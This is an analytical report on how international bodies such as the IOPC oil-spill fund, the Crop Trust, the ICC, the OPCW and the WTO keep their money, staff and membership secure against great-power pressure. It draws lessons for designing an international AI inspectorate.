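The oil-spill funds bill companies directly. The largest, the 1992 Fund, pays victims of tanker spills when the damage exceeds what the shipowner's insurance has to cover. A company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a member state in one year.

The fund sets a rate per tonne by dividing the amount it needs by the total tonnes these companies received. Its latest general levy was £8 million on 1.445 billion tonnes, or about half a penny a tonne. A supertanker carrying 300,000 tonnes therefore adds roughly £1,660 to a refinery's bill. The fund also charged £26.5 million for three spills.

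Companies have paid reliably. By October 2025, only 0.42% of all the money the 1992 Fund had ever levied was unpaid, according to IOPC Funds' *Rapport sur les contributions* (2025). The bill is small for an oil company, and member states must make the company's duty to pay enforceable under their own laws.

The burden is also well spread. IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026) records that India received 17% of the oil in 2024, and Japan and South Korea about 10% each. The fund charges companies where the oil lands, wherever it came from. An AI body could similarly charge large buyers of AI services in every member state. This would raise money from many more countries than a levy on the companies that develop the most advanced models, which would fall mostly on the United States and China.

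The oil levy has never been tested by a dispute with either power, though. The United States is not a member, and China has joined only for Hong Kong, which received 0.41% of the oil. The fund's work is also easier than an inspectorate's, because it compensates fishermen and pays for cleaning beaches.

Governments still have some control over the money, because each has to tell the fund which companies received oil and how much. At the end of 2025, 30 members were missing reports, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Dominican Republic had sent none since 1999. The fund can now send bills based on its own estimates, and in March 2025 it billed six states this way. Panama responded by sending its reports. The other five still owed £769,848 that October.

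The fund has some leverage over governments. If a state's reports or its companies' payments are two years behind, the fund assesses that government's claims but delays paying them. In December 2024 two Russian tankers, Volgoneft 212 and Volgoneft 239, were wrecked near the Kerch Strait. Russia was on the list for delayed payment at the end of 2025, and two Russian companies owed the fund £58,195. A government whose coast has been polluted has good reason to make its companies pay a debt that small.

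The leverage has limits. In 2017 the members wrote off two other Russian debts, which had reached a total of £826,497, because Russia had not corrected faulty oil reports in time. The treaty requires a state to compensate the fund for losses caused by its failure to report, but Russia argued that this clause did not apply because it had submitted reports, even if they were inaccurate.

Banks can also stop the levy even when both sides want it paid. On 11 May 2023 an Iranian company tried to pay what it owed, but banking sanctions blocked the transfer. By October 2025 its debt had reached £1.36 million, about 42% of the fund's arrears. The fund stopped charging the company interest, and Iran asked for leniency at the UN's shipping agency, according to Lloyd's List's *Sanctions stopping Iran paying into oil spill fund*.

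### Living off investments

An endowment is money that a body invests so that it can fund itself from the returns. The Crop Trust, an international organisation in Bonn that helps preserve seeds of food crops, has one of the few endowments in the international system. It was worth $398 million at the end of 2025, according to the Crop Trust's *Finance and Investment*. The investments returned 14.3% that year, up from 7.3% in 2024, and the organisation spent $21 million.

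By the end of June 2026, Germany had given the endowment $83.2 million and the United States $81.5 million, together more than half of the $302.3 million paid in (Crop Trust, 2026). Either government can refuse to give more, but doing so would not take back its earlier gifts. An endowment protects a body against a donor that withdraws support better than any other method in use.

An endowment is hard to raise because it has to be so large. If a body can safely spend 4% of its endowment each year, an annual budget of $100 million requires $2.5 billion. The Crop Trust has raised about an eighth of that since it was founded in 2004. Its donors have also given more for specific projects than for the endowment, probably because a politician can point to a project.

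Governments can help by lending a body money to invest. In 2017 Germany's development bank lent the Crop Trust €50 million on easy terms, and the Crop Trust invested it. By the end of 2025 the Crop Trust still owed €33 million, but the investment was worth €38.6 million. The Crop Trust planned to repay the loan early and keep the gain. This works only if the investments earn more than the loan costs, and a bad year on the markets could leave a body owing more than its investments are worth.

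A state can also freeze investments held by its banks. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. An AI body that kept its endowment in American shares would be protected if Congress refused to pay US dues, but the US Treasury could still freeze the shares.

The table compares the methods for a made-up body that spends $100 million a year and falls out with a state that would normally pay 22% of that.

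| Method | Shortfall in the first year | Who could still cut the money off |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dues | $22 million | Any large payer |
| Dues with a 10% cap | $10 million | Several large payers acting together |
| Loss of vote for arrears | $22 million, unless the state gives in | A state that can do without its vote |
| Two years' dues in advance | None | The same state, from the third year |
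| Reserve of $50 million | None; the reserve lasts 27 months | The members, by voting to return it |
| Fees for a service | Small, if the state's companies keep buying | A government that leaves or holds back the fees |
| Inspection charges | Whatever the state refuses to pay | The state under inspection |
| Levy on industry | Up to the whole share of the state's companies | Governments that hide or protect their companies, and banks |
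| Endowment | None | A state whose banks hold the investments |

A sensible founder would combine several of these measures. A cap makes the gap smaller, so the same reserve lasts longer. With a 10% cap, for instance, the $50 million reserve in the table would last five years instead of 27 months.

### The Court's money in the bank

By the usual measures, the International Criminal Court's finances were sound in the spring of 2026. On 30 April it had €118.4 million in its General Fund, which pays for its daily work, €13.3 million in its Working Capital Fund and €7.0 million in its Contingency Fund. Members had already paid about 94% of their dues, according to the Court's *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026).

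Members had approved a budget of €195.5 million for 2025, and the Court proposed €197.5 million for 2026, or about €16.5 million a month (International Criminal Court, 2025). At that rate, the General Fund alone would have lasted just over seven months from the end of April. All three funds together would have lasted almost eight and a half months, into January 2027, when that year's dues start to arrive.

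The Court's two reserves together hold €20.3 million, enough to fund all its work for about five weeks. Japan, the largest payer, covers roughly 14% of the dues. If it alone stopped paying, the reserves could replace its share for nearly nine months. The United States is not a member, so it could cause a similar shortfall only by persuading members to leave.

The Contingency Fund was meant for surprises such as an unexpected arrest or a new investigation (Coalition for the ICC, *What happened at the 23rd session of the Assembly of States Parties?*, 2025). In December 2024, two months before the current sanctions began, the members also allowed the Court to use it for the extra costs of sanctions (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The money could pay for new software or a more expensive supplier, if the Court can transfer it.

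A bank balance is only a bank's promise to pay when the customer asks. To pay salaries, the Court has to tell its bank to send money to its employees' banks, and any bank along the way can refuse. If the Court's bank closes the account, it has to return the balance, but it can only send the money to another bank that will take the Court as a customer. Until the Court finds one, it could own €118.4 million and be unable to pay its staff. In the formula for reserve cover, R should therefore include only money that a body can move, so a body that can't move any of its savings has zero months of cover.

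New dues can also get stuck, as the Iranian oil company's payment did. If members pay as promptly as they did in 2026, most of the Court's annual income will be in the bank, and so at risk, when the main American licence expires on 7 April 2027. The Court could ask members to pay quarterly so that a bank's refusal would trap less money at once, but it would then have less in hand if a member stopped paying.

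## How can staff and daily operations be protected?

A body with a secure budget can still lose its staff and the services it uses. In 2002 the United States persuaded the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, to dismiss its director-general three years before his term ended.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had run the OPCW since it opened in 1997, and its members had re-elected him unanimously in 2000. By early 2002 he was trying to persuade Iraq to join the chemical weapons treaty, which would have let his inspectors into the country. The United States accused him of mismanaging money and demoralising his staff. Bustani said the real reason was his work on Iraq, because inspectors who found no weapons would have weakened the case for an invasion. The OPCW was short of money, partly because members, including the United States, had paid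 late.

In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to declare no confidence in Bustani. Seventeen members voted for the motion, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, where two-thirds of the votes cast is enough and abstentions do not count. It had also threatened to withhold its dues, which were 22% of the total. On 22 April the members dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

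Only a third of the OPCW's 145 members had voted to remove him, so the result depended on how the rules counted everyone else.

| Rule for removal | Votes needed that day | Would 48 have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast (the actual rule) | 37 | Yes |
| More than half of all members | 73 | No |
| Two-thirds of all members | 97 | No |

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for dozens of international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. The judges reasoned that members may not end a fixed-term appointment whenever they like, because that would expose officials to political pressure. They also found the accusations too vague. The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages, but it did not reinstate him. Rogelio Pfirter of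 Argentina had by then held the post for a year. The OPCW had to pay the award from its own budget, so the ruling cost the United States very little.

A treaty could delay any dismissal until a tribunal has ruled on it, and could set a short deadline for the ruling. But this would also keep a director who had behaved badly in the job for longer.

The Court's members had to deal with such allegations in 2026. The Assembly's Bureau suspended the prosecutor, Karim Khan, on 8 June over allegations of sexual misconduct, which he denies, and members dismissed him at a special session on 24 July, according to *ICC–NGO Roundtables 2026* (2026) by ULAG, a Ukrainian legal group. Under the Rome Statute, more than half of all members, or 63 of 125, must vote to remove a prosecutor. Removing a judge takes the votes of two-thirds of all members, after two-thirds of the other judges have recommended it.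 Requiring that recommendation makes a purely political dismissal much harder, and an AI body could copy this step by having a panel of independent judges examine the evidence before members vote.

### An appeals court with no judges

A state that can't remove officials may still be able to block their replacements. The World Trade Organization's appeals court, the Appellate Body, had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Members served four-year terms that could be renewed once. Governments filled the seats by consensus, so a single objection was enough to leave one empty.

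The United States had lost a series of cases before the Appellate Body over "zeroing", a way of calculating duties on goods that foreign companies sell too cheaply. Suppose a company charges $100 for a product at home and exports one shipment at $90 and another at $110. On average, it isn't undercutting its home price. But zeroing ignores the $110 sale, so the company appears to be selling too cheaply and has to pay a duty.

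In May 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO's Appellate Body, citing rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. The terms of two of the last three members ended on 10 December 2019, which left too few to hear an appeal.

US administrations of both parties complained that the court exceeded its powers, treated its own rulings as binding precedent and missed its 90-day deadline. The court did miss the deadline, and other governments shared some of the other complaints. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador drafted principles that addressed many of these points, but Washington rejected them as inadequate, so it isn't clear what concession would have ended the blockade.

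The blockade also helped other countries that lost cases. A government that loses before a first-level panel can appeal to the empty court, and the ruling does not bind it while the appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022 over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did it the following month over its steel tariffs. About 30 rulings have been appealed this way.

In April 2020 the European Union, China and a group of other members set up a substitute appeals system under a WTO rule that allows two sides to agree on arbitration. Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal, and their decision is binding. The first ruling, in December 2022, concerned Colombian duties on European frozen chips. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the EU against China in a dispute over patent lawsuits. Japan and Britain have since joined. The system has kept appeals going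 among its members, including one great power, China, but it can't hear a case against the United States without American consent.

Different rules on appointments would have made the blockade harder. The United States punished Chang by refusing a second term, a threat that a single long term would remove. The Criminal Court's judges serve nine years and normally can't stand again. Officials could also stay in office until their successors arrive, so that a blockade wouldn't empty the court. But a government that likes the current officials could then keep them there indefinitely by blocking everyone else.

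Another option is to switch to a majority vote if members can't reach consensus within, say, 90 days. But members have to be willing to use it. The WTO's general rules allow votes when consensus fails, and some trade lawyers urged governments to fill the vacant Appellate Body seats that way. The governments never did, partly because they feared the United States would leave.

### Replacing American software

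The Court's judges are elected, so no single government can leave its bench empty. Its suppliers are a much greater weakness. An official said that over 90% of the Court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025, according to Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026).

This dependence grew out of ordinary purchasing decisions. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* cites a 2018 list of the Court's five main software products, three of them from Microsoft. It also draws on an interview with Herman von Hebel, who became the Court's registrar in 2013. He recalled that a technology supplier's nationality was not yet discussed, and complained that members had insisted on "zero growth" in the budget, at the expense of IT security.

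On 31 October 2025 the Court confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German government. OpenDesk is open source, so anyone may run and modify the code, and an American company can't withdraw it by cancelling a licence. The Court still needs people to maintain the package and machines to run it on. In December 2025 it was still looking for an alternative to Microsoft's cloud services, according to Asem (2025) in *ICC has taken 'confidential' measures to protect court from US sanctions*.

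The prosecutors' evidence systems are probably harder to replace than email and word processing. In 2022 the Court signed a $2.5 million contract, which runs until 2027, with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores evidence and helps staff search it. A second system, eVault, comes from a company in Boston. The Court has backed up evidence in case it loses Microsoft's services, but a backup preserves the files without the tools for searching them.

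In May 2026 the International Criminal Court's budget committee reviewed an initiative called Operation Tech Autonomy and a trust fund, with €40.27 million in pledges, for the prosecutors' technology and specialist staff. The committee wanted the Court to assess how far the tools bought with the fund's money depended on particular suppliers and countries.

The published budgets contain little money specifically for sanctions. For 2026, the International Criminal Court proposed €0.30 million to address the financial and technological effects of sanctions, about 0.15% of its total budget. A separate cybersecurity plan, which followed a cyberattack in 2023, provides €8.3 million over three years. The Court offset other cost increases by spending €1.05 million less on that plan in 2026 than in 2025. The trust funds that pay for some software licences are running out, as the Court's budget committee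 warned in 2025, so members will have to cover those costs through their dues.

These figures may not show the full cost, because most of the Court's precautions are secret. President Akane told members in December 2025 that publishing them would make them less effective. This is reasonable, since a supplier named publicly could be sanctioned next. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the precautions would work. The budget committee had advised the Court in 2025 to test them "where necessary", and the committee's members hear about progress in closed sessions.

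### Paying salaries early

The Court has also protected its staff by paying them before a bank could stop the transfers. *Exclusive-International Criminal Court prepares for possible US sanctions* (van den Berg and Deutsch, 2025) reported that it paid salaries three months ahead in January 2025, shortly before the first sanctions of Trump's second term. That September, the Court paid staff for the rest of 2025, according to Dawn. By September 2026 it was again paying months in advance and had found workarounds for banking and health insurance, according to *ICC ‘buffered’ itself against US sanctions, deputy prosecutor says* (The News International, 2026). The Court has not published their details.

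Paying staff early is simple but requires a lot of cash. Staff costs are about 73% of the Court's regular budget, or roughly €11.8 million a month at the level proposed for 2026. To pay staff for April to December 2027 before the main licence expires on 7 April, the Court would need about €106 million at the start of the year. Japan, its largest contributor, has promised to pay its dues in advance, as AFP's *Japan says to advance ICC funding after US sanctions* (2026) reported. Other large contributors would have to do the same.

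Early payment would leave the Court with less money for witnesses, travel and suppliers. The Court would also have to recover money from anyone who resigned, and it would face the same problem again the following January. Paying early does little for the officials the United States has sanctioned by name, because their banks may refuse the transfer.

### Looking for a public bank

A lasting solution requires a bank that American penalties can't easily deter. The Court currently banks with ABN Amro, a large Dutch bank that could face heavy penalties if it keeps the Court as a client after April, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions*. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, calls the search for a solution "challenging" in The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026).

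On 2 December 2026 Amnesty International and FIDH asked the EU to give the Court access to the European Central Bank (ECB) or other public banks, according to Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026). The ECB's statute allows it to carry out banking transactions with international organisations. It could hold the Court's euros and send them through the euro area central banks' own payment system, without using an American bank. The United States has sanctioned the central banks of Iran, Russia and Venezuela, but sanctioning the ECB would disrupt American banks and trade far more.

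The ECB is independent, though, and governments can't order it to take a customer. Europe's public banks were very cautious about Iran in 2018. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lender, refused to do business in Iran because it raised money from American investors. Germany's central bank changed its terms so it could refuse a transfer of €300 million in cash to Tehran. Britain, France and Germany then set up a company, INSTEX, to handle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, in 2020, and closed in 2023.

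The Court would be an easier customer than Iran because it spends only about €200 million a year, mostly on salaries, and most of its employees work in a euro country. But the employees' own banks could refuse the salary payments, and the Court would still need private banks for its dollar payments.

### Compensation and help from the host

A body could promise to compensate staff for what sanctions cost them and their families, such as a cancelled mortgage or a lawyer's bill. This would be affordable. If each of the Court's 13 sanctioned officials lost €100,000 a year, a made-up figure, full compensation would cost €1.3 million a year, less than 0.7% of the Court's budget. The promise would have to last as long as the sanctions, which can continue after someone leaves office, as they did for Khan.

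Delivering the money is harder, because a bank that rejects a judge's salary will probably reject her compensation too. The host state could cover some expenses directly, for example by providing housing or a loan. But money can't replace a visa. Even a judge who expects compensation may not want her children to go through the retaliation.

Host states can also help suppliers. The Dutch government has been talking to the Court's technology companies to discourage over-compliance with sanctions. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher at the Asser Institute, proposes that it also guarantee protection for Dutch-based companies that keep serving the Court. A guarantee could cover a caterer's fine, but it couldn't restore a bank's access to dollars or shield its executives from prosecution in New York. It would also make the Court more dependent on one government, which has its own reasons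 to stay on good terms with the United States.

### Copies of the evidence

Storing evidence in several countries protects it against a supplier's withdrawal or a hostile host country. Estonia has done this with government records since it signed a treaty with Luxembourg in 2017, which gives the Estonian servers there much the same immunity as an embassy. An international body would need a similar agreement with each country that held a copy. Without one, a local court could order someone to hand over the evidence.

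Every extra copy gives spies another target. Suppose five countries each hold a readable copy, and each has a 5% chance of a break-in during the year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is about 23%. The body can reduce this risk by encrypting the files and splitting the key into five parts, any three of which can unlock them. A thief would then need to break into three sites, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening. The body could still read its files after losing two parts of the key. In practice the risks are not independent, because one intelligence service may attack all five sites through the same software flaw.

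### Findings without names

Governments can punish individuals more easily when they know who decided what. The State Department cited two judges' votes when it sanctioned them in December 2025. An AI body could publish its findings in the name of a panel and keep the panel's membership secret.

Anonymous judges would be unacceptable in a criminal court. Peru tried terrorism suspects before "faceless judges" in the 1990s, and in 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that this violated the right to a fair trial, because defendants could not know whether a judge was impartial or competent. The objection is weaker for an inspectorate that makes findings about states and does not imprison anyone. But the accused state would still have a fair complaint if it could not check the panel for conflicts of interest.

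Secrecy is also hard to maintain because inspectors have to show their faces at the sites they visit and few people have the necessary expertise. A compromise is to publish a pool of, say, 30 experts without revealing which three handled a case. A government seeking revenge would then have to sanction all 30 or guess. That might deter a cautious government, but probably not the United States, which was willing to sanction a whole court.

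The WTO uses a milder form of anonymity. Its rulings name the three people who heard the case but do not attribute individual opinions to them. This did not protect Chang, whom the United States held responsible for rulings he had made jointly with two colleagues.

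## Would a great power join, and stay in, a body it could not punish?

Every protection for a body's money, staff or evidence also takes some control away from the governments that create the body. A great power may therefore refuse to join a well-protected body, as the United States, Russia and China refused to join the International Criminal Court. Legal scholars have long disagreed about whether states should want independent international judges.

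### The case for judges whom states control

*Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (Posner and Yoo, 2005) makes the best-known argument against independent tribunals. It calls a tribunal dependent if the two states in a dispute appoint its members for that dispute alone and don't have to use them again. An independent tribunal has permanent judges with fixed terms, and one state can bring a case against another without the other's consent to that particular case. Posner and Yoo argue that dependent tribunals work better because states use and obey them.

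A state obeys a tribunal's ruling if it expects to gain more from using the tribunal in future than it lost in the case, since no police force makes it obey. The tribunal supplies facts that neither side can credibly supply alone. For example, when the Rio Grande flooded in 1864, it left a tract of land between its old and new courses. Under the treaties between the United States and Mexico, the border moved with the river if the river shifted by slow erosion, but stayed where it was if the river jumped to a new course. Each government had experts who favoured its own claim, so a neutral outsider could help decide how the river had moved.

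Arbitrators who want more work have reason to be fair to both sides, since either can refuse to hire them next time. Permanent judges don't need repeat business, so Posner and Yoo fear that they will follow their ideals or the interests of other countries, and that states will then ignore the judges.

Their river example fits their argument poorly, because the United States rejected the arbitrators' award in 1911. But the compliance figures they collected do support their argument. Those figures come from arbitrations between 1794 and 1989 and from the International Court of Justice (the World Court) up to 2003.

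| How the case arose | Cases with a known outcome | Share in which the state complied |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 220 | 94% |
| World Court, by special agreement | 14 | 86% |
| World Court, under a clause in a treaty | 15 | 60% |
| World Court, under compulsory jurisdiction | 10 | 40% |

Under compulsory jurisdiction, a state agrees in advance that any other state that has done the same may sue it. Both sides complied more often the more freely they had consented to the particular case.

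These figures are weak evidence, though. The 40% comes from four cases out of ten, and the outcomes of another 20 are unknown. The 94% compliance rate for arbitration leaves out 247 cases with no recorded outcome, and would fall to 44% if the loser disobeyed in all of them. States may also save their easiest disputes for special agreements, as Posner and Yoo admit.

Their best example is the Iran–US Claims Tribunal, set up in 1981 after the hostage crisis. Iran and the United States each chose three judges, and those six chose three neutral ones. The tribunal settled nearly all of some 3,900 claims, awarding more than $2 billion to Americans and about $1 billion to Iranians. But part of Iran's frozen money was held in a foreign bank that paid the American winners directly. That arrangement probably encouraged compliance as much as the choice of judges did.

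World trade offers a closer comparison, because the subject stayed much the same while the judges changed. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling. Under the WTO, rulings were adopted almost automatically, though the loser could appeal. Losing governments complied fully in 54% of cases under the old system and 73% under the new one, but Posner and Yoo note that the difference is not statistically significant. In disputes between Europe and the United States, compliance fell from 10 of 16 cases to 2 of 6. These figures give little support to the idea that more independent judges improve compliance, but they don't show that independence reduces it either.

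### The case for judges whom states can't control

Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, reply that an agreement is worth more if its members expect one another to keep it. A tribunal discourages cheating by detecting it and publicly labelling it a breach. Other states may then retaliate, trust the cheating state less in later deals, or find allies among its voters and companies. A tribunal that gives in to pressure can't discourage cheating this way, because every member knows that a strong government will get the ruling it wants.

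Helfer and Slaughter also accuse Posner and Yoo of choosing convenient cases. Posner and Yoo's study covered 11 kinds of tribunal and left out at least 15 others, 13 of which had permanent judges, fixed terms and compulsory jurisdiction. It set aside the two European courts, which states obey about 80% of the time, arguing that Europe is unusually united. If independence put states off, they would be unlikely to keep creating independent courts and bringing cases to them. By one count that Helfer and Slaughter cite, international courts had heard 18,277 cases by 2002, more than 80% of them in the previous 13 years.

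The popularity of independent courts doesn't show that they are effective, and Helfer and Slaughter concede that nobody yet knew whether the newer ones would work. Much of the growth also came from Europe, where Posner and Yoo expected independent courts to do well.

Helfer and Slaughter's argument is strongest when two states can settle a dispute in a way that harms others. Suppose two countries quarrel over migratory fish that other countries also depend on. Arbitrators who need to please both may let both catch more, leaving fewer fish for the rest. An AI agreement has the same weakness. If the United States and China jointly controlled the judges, each could forgive the other's dangerous training run, and the rest of the world would bear part of the risk.

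They accept, however, that dependent tribunals may do just as well in disputes between two states, because each state can respond directly if the other cheats. They also favour "constrained independence", in which governments keep some influence over judges by drafting precise rules, choosing the judges, setting the budget and, as a last resort, leaving.

A made-up example shows why each side has a point. Suppose an AI agreement is worth $10 billion a year to a great power, or $100 billion over ten years, because its rival also obeys the agreement. Obeying an adverse finding would cost the power $30 billion, and defying it would end the agreement, so the power should obey. If the judges are so timid that the rival cheats freely, the agreement is worth only $2 billion a year, or $20 billion over the decade, and the power should defy the finding. If the judges are so hostile that they rule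 against the power five times in the decade, obeying costs $150 billion, and it should leave.

Where great powers are concerned, events since 2005 support Posner and Yoo more than Helfer and Slaughter. Posner and Yoo predicted that the International Criminal Court would be ineffective, and attributed the American refusal to join to the lack of a veto over prosecutions. They went too far in predicting that only states without significant military operations abroad would remain members, since Britain and France still belong. Helfer and Slaughter had counted powerful states' influence over WTO appointments as a safeguard against judges who overreach, but the United States later used that influence to leave the WTO's appeals court without judges.

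### Independence, accountability and transparency

A founder who prefers independent judges still has to give up some accountability or transparency. Scholars of international courts describe a "judicial trilemma", in which a court can fully have at most two of these three qualities. Independence means judges decide on the facts and the law. Accountability means governments can check judges, mainly by deciding whether to reappoint them. Transparency means outsiders can see how each judge voted.

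If judges can serve again and their votes are public, a government knows which ones to drop. The EU's Court of Justice, whose judges serve renewable six-year terms, avoids this by keeping votes secret and publishing a single judgment with no dissents. The European Court of Human Rights publishes dissents by name, but since 2010 its judges have served a single nine-year term. Judges at the World Court sign their dissents and can stand again, which leaves their independence more exposed than at the other two courts.

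In the trilemma, reappointment is a government's main means of pressuring a judge, but sanctions have changed that. The Criminal Court's judges serve single terms and vote publicly, so by the trilemma they should be independent, yet the United States sanctioned two of them for their votes. An AI body that feared the same treatment would need single terms and unsigned findings, so it would have to give up both accountability and transparency.

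### Leaving the World Court in the middle of a case

A member can usually leave a body, however the body chooses its judges, and most treaties set the terms for leaving. If a treaty doesn't mention leaving, the general rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow it only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The state must then give a year's notice. After it leaves, it must still meet the duties it has already incurred.

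Notice periods for leaving a treaty or international body vary with what states think is at stake. The usual wait is six months to a year, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. Under UNESCO's constitution, a departure takes effect at the end of the following calendar year, and the state still owes any debts. Arms control treaties allow much quicker exits, because governments won't bind themselves for long when they think their survival is in question. A state can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention after 90 days and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after three months, if it explains which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave one day's notice when it left the nuclear treaty in 2003, arguing that it had already served the other 89 days when it began to leave in 1993. States would probably demand a similar exit clause in an AI agreement.

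The United States tested a notice rule in 1984. When it accepted the World Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1946, it had promised to give six months' notice before ending its acceptance. On 6 April 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the acceptance no longer covered disputes arising from Central America. Three days later Nicaragua sued over American attacks on its facilities and the mining of its ports.

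That November the court held that the promise of six months' notice still bound the United States and that the case could proceed. The Reagan administration accused Nicaragua of misusing the court for political ends and stopped taking part in the case. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction altogether. The notice came too late to stop the case. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law, but the United States ignored the judgment.

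The notice rule therefore preserved the finding but did nothing to enforce it. The United States also lost little by leaving compulsory jurisdiction. It gave up the right to sue other states under it but kept its seat and veto at the UN, and an American judge stayed on the court.

The United States made a similar choice 20 years later. In 2004 the World Court ruled that American courts must review the cases of Mexican prisoners whom the police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. In March 2005 the United States left the protocol that gave the court power over such disputes, but it stayed in the consular convention itself, which protects Americans arrested abroad. A state has little reason to stay under a court it dislikes if it can leave and still keep the treaty.

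The Criminal Court's statute has a stronger rule, under which a member's departure takes effect a year after notice and does not end the Court's power over crimes committed while the state was a member. The Philippines left in March 2019, a year after President Rodrigo Duterte gave notice in response to the prosecutor's examination of his war on drugs. In March 2025 the Philippine police arrested him on the Court's warrant, over killings that took place before the exit took effect. The rule allowed the case to continue for six years after the exit, but Duterte reached The Hague only because a government that had fallen out with him was willing to send him.

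### The threat that changed postal rates

The United States did much better by threatening to leave the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that sets the rules for international mail. The union also set the fees that postal services could charge for delivering small parcels from abroad. American officials complained that these fees were so low that a seller in China could sometimes send a parcel to an American customer for less than an American seller could.

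In October 2018 the Trump administration gave a year's notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union. The union called a special congress in Geneva in September 2019, where members agreed to let countries that receive a lot of mail set their own rates from July 2020. The United States then cancelled its notice before the year was up.

Without a deal, the United States would have had to arrange mail delivery with other countries separately, and those countries would have lost agreed terms for reaching American customers. The notice period gave both sides a deadline. It also helped that they were arguing about a price, which governments can compromise on.

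An inspectorate can't honestly settle a finding in this way, because a company either exceeded a limit or it didn't. But members could still raise the limit afterwards, which could make the next finding impossible. A threat to leave an AI body is therefore more likely to change its rules than to change a finding already on record.

### Sixty-six bodies to leave, and the ones worth keeping

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered his government to leave 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. For the UN entities, withdrawal means the United States stops taking part or paying "to the extent permitted by law". His review of other bodies was still open.

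The administration's main reasons concerned policy and money. In *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*, the White House objected to "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs", and to billions of dollars spent with little return. Secretary of State Rubio also called the bodies redundant or mismanaged, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). The White House complained that such organisations often criticise American policies, which comes close to a retaliatory motive, but it named no ruling it wanted reversed.

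The list is less drastic than its length suggests. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, but von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful of these on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Many of the other entries are forums, funds or coalitions. One entry, the UN University, has no member states, so the United States can't resign from it.

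The omissions are more revealing. The list leaves out the UN itself, the World Bank (where the United States has the largest vote), the International Telecommunication Union, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Universal Postal Union.

These technical bodies provide things a state would struggle to get alone. The telecommunication union coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits so that one country's satellites don't drown out another's. The aviation organisation's standards help countries accept one another's aircraft and pilots. The IAEA can send inspectors to nuclear sites in countries that would never admit Americans. By contrast, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is on the list, publishes its reports for everyone, so a government that leaves can still read them, though it loses its say in the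 wording.

Benefits don't explain the whole list, which includes an agreement against piracy in Asia and a study group on lead and zinc, both of which do practical work. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think influence matters too, because the administration mostly chose smaller bodies where the United States has less influence. Many of the bodies also work on climate, development or women's rights, which the administration had already turned against. These explanations overlap, and we can't separate them using the list alone.

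The contrast still suggests that a great power might stay in an AI body to get reliable information about its rival's data centres. That information would be hard to get elsewhere, particularly for the United States seeking it about China. But if the body published everything, a state could leave and still read the reports. The body might have to publish its findings and reserve the detailed inspection reports for members.

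### When states leave

To see whether these American cases are typical, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. States were more likely to leave when their policies had drifted from those of other members. They were also more likely to leave when their power was declining, perhaps because they expected to bargain from a weaker position later. Nationalism and populism had no consistent effect.

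States were also no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. That is encouraging for an AI body, but the states most afraid of enforcement may never have joined. The United States, for example, never joined the International Criminal Court, so it can't appear in the data as a state that left.

By some calculations, governments carry out about 10% of their threats to leave international organisations. The share may be different in regional organisations, where Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits since 1945, though some of those states may have left without threatening first. About half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it.

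A great power's exit is more dangerous than most because others may follow. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more countries, including France, had left by 2017, though the agency survived. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that withdrawals generally kill organisations (*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, 2024). But the danger grows when founding members leave, and the United States and China would almost certainly be founders of any serious AI body.

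### Which exit rules deter and which only delay

A notice period mostly just delays a state's withdrawal. The delay can help, because voters may change the government before the period ends, as they did during the first American withdrawal from the WHO. A period longer than four years would always include an American presidential election. But a state can stop paying and cooperating during the notice period, as the United States did the second time, so a longer period may only prolong the dispute.

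Debts that a state still owes after it leaves don't deter it much from leaving either, as the bill left unpaid at the WHO shows. A deposit of two years' dues, forfeited on exit, would be a stronger deterrent, though the sum would be small for a great power.

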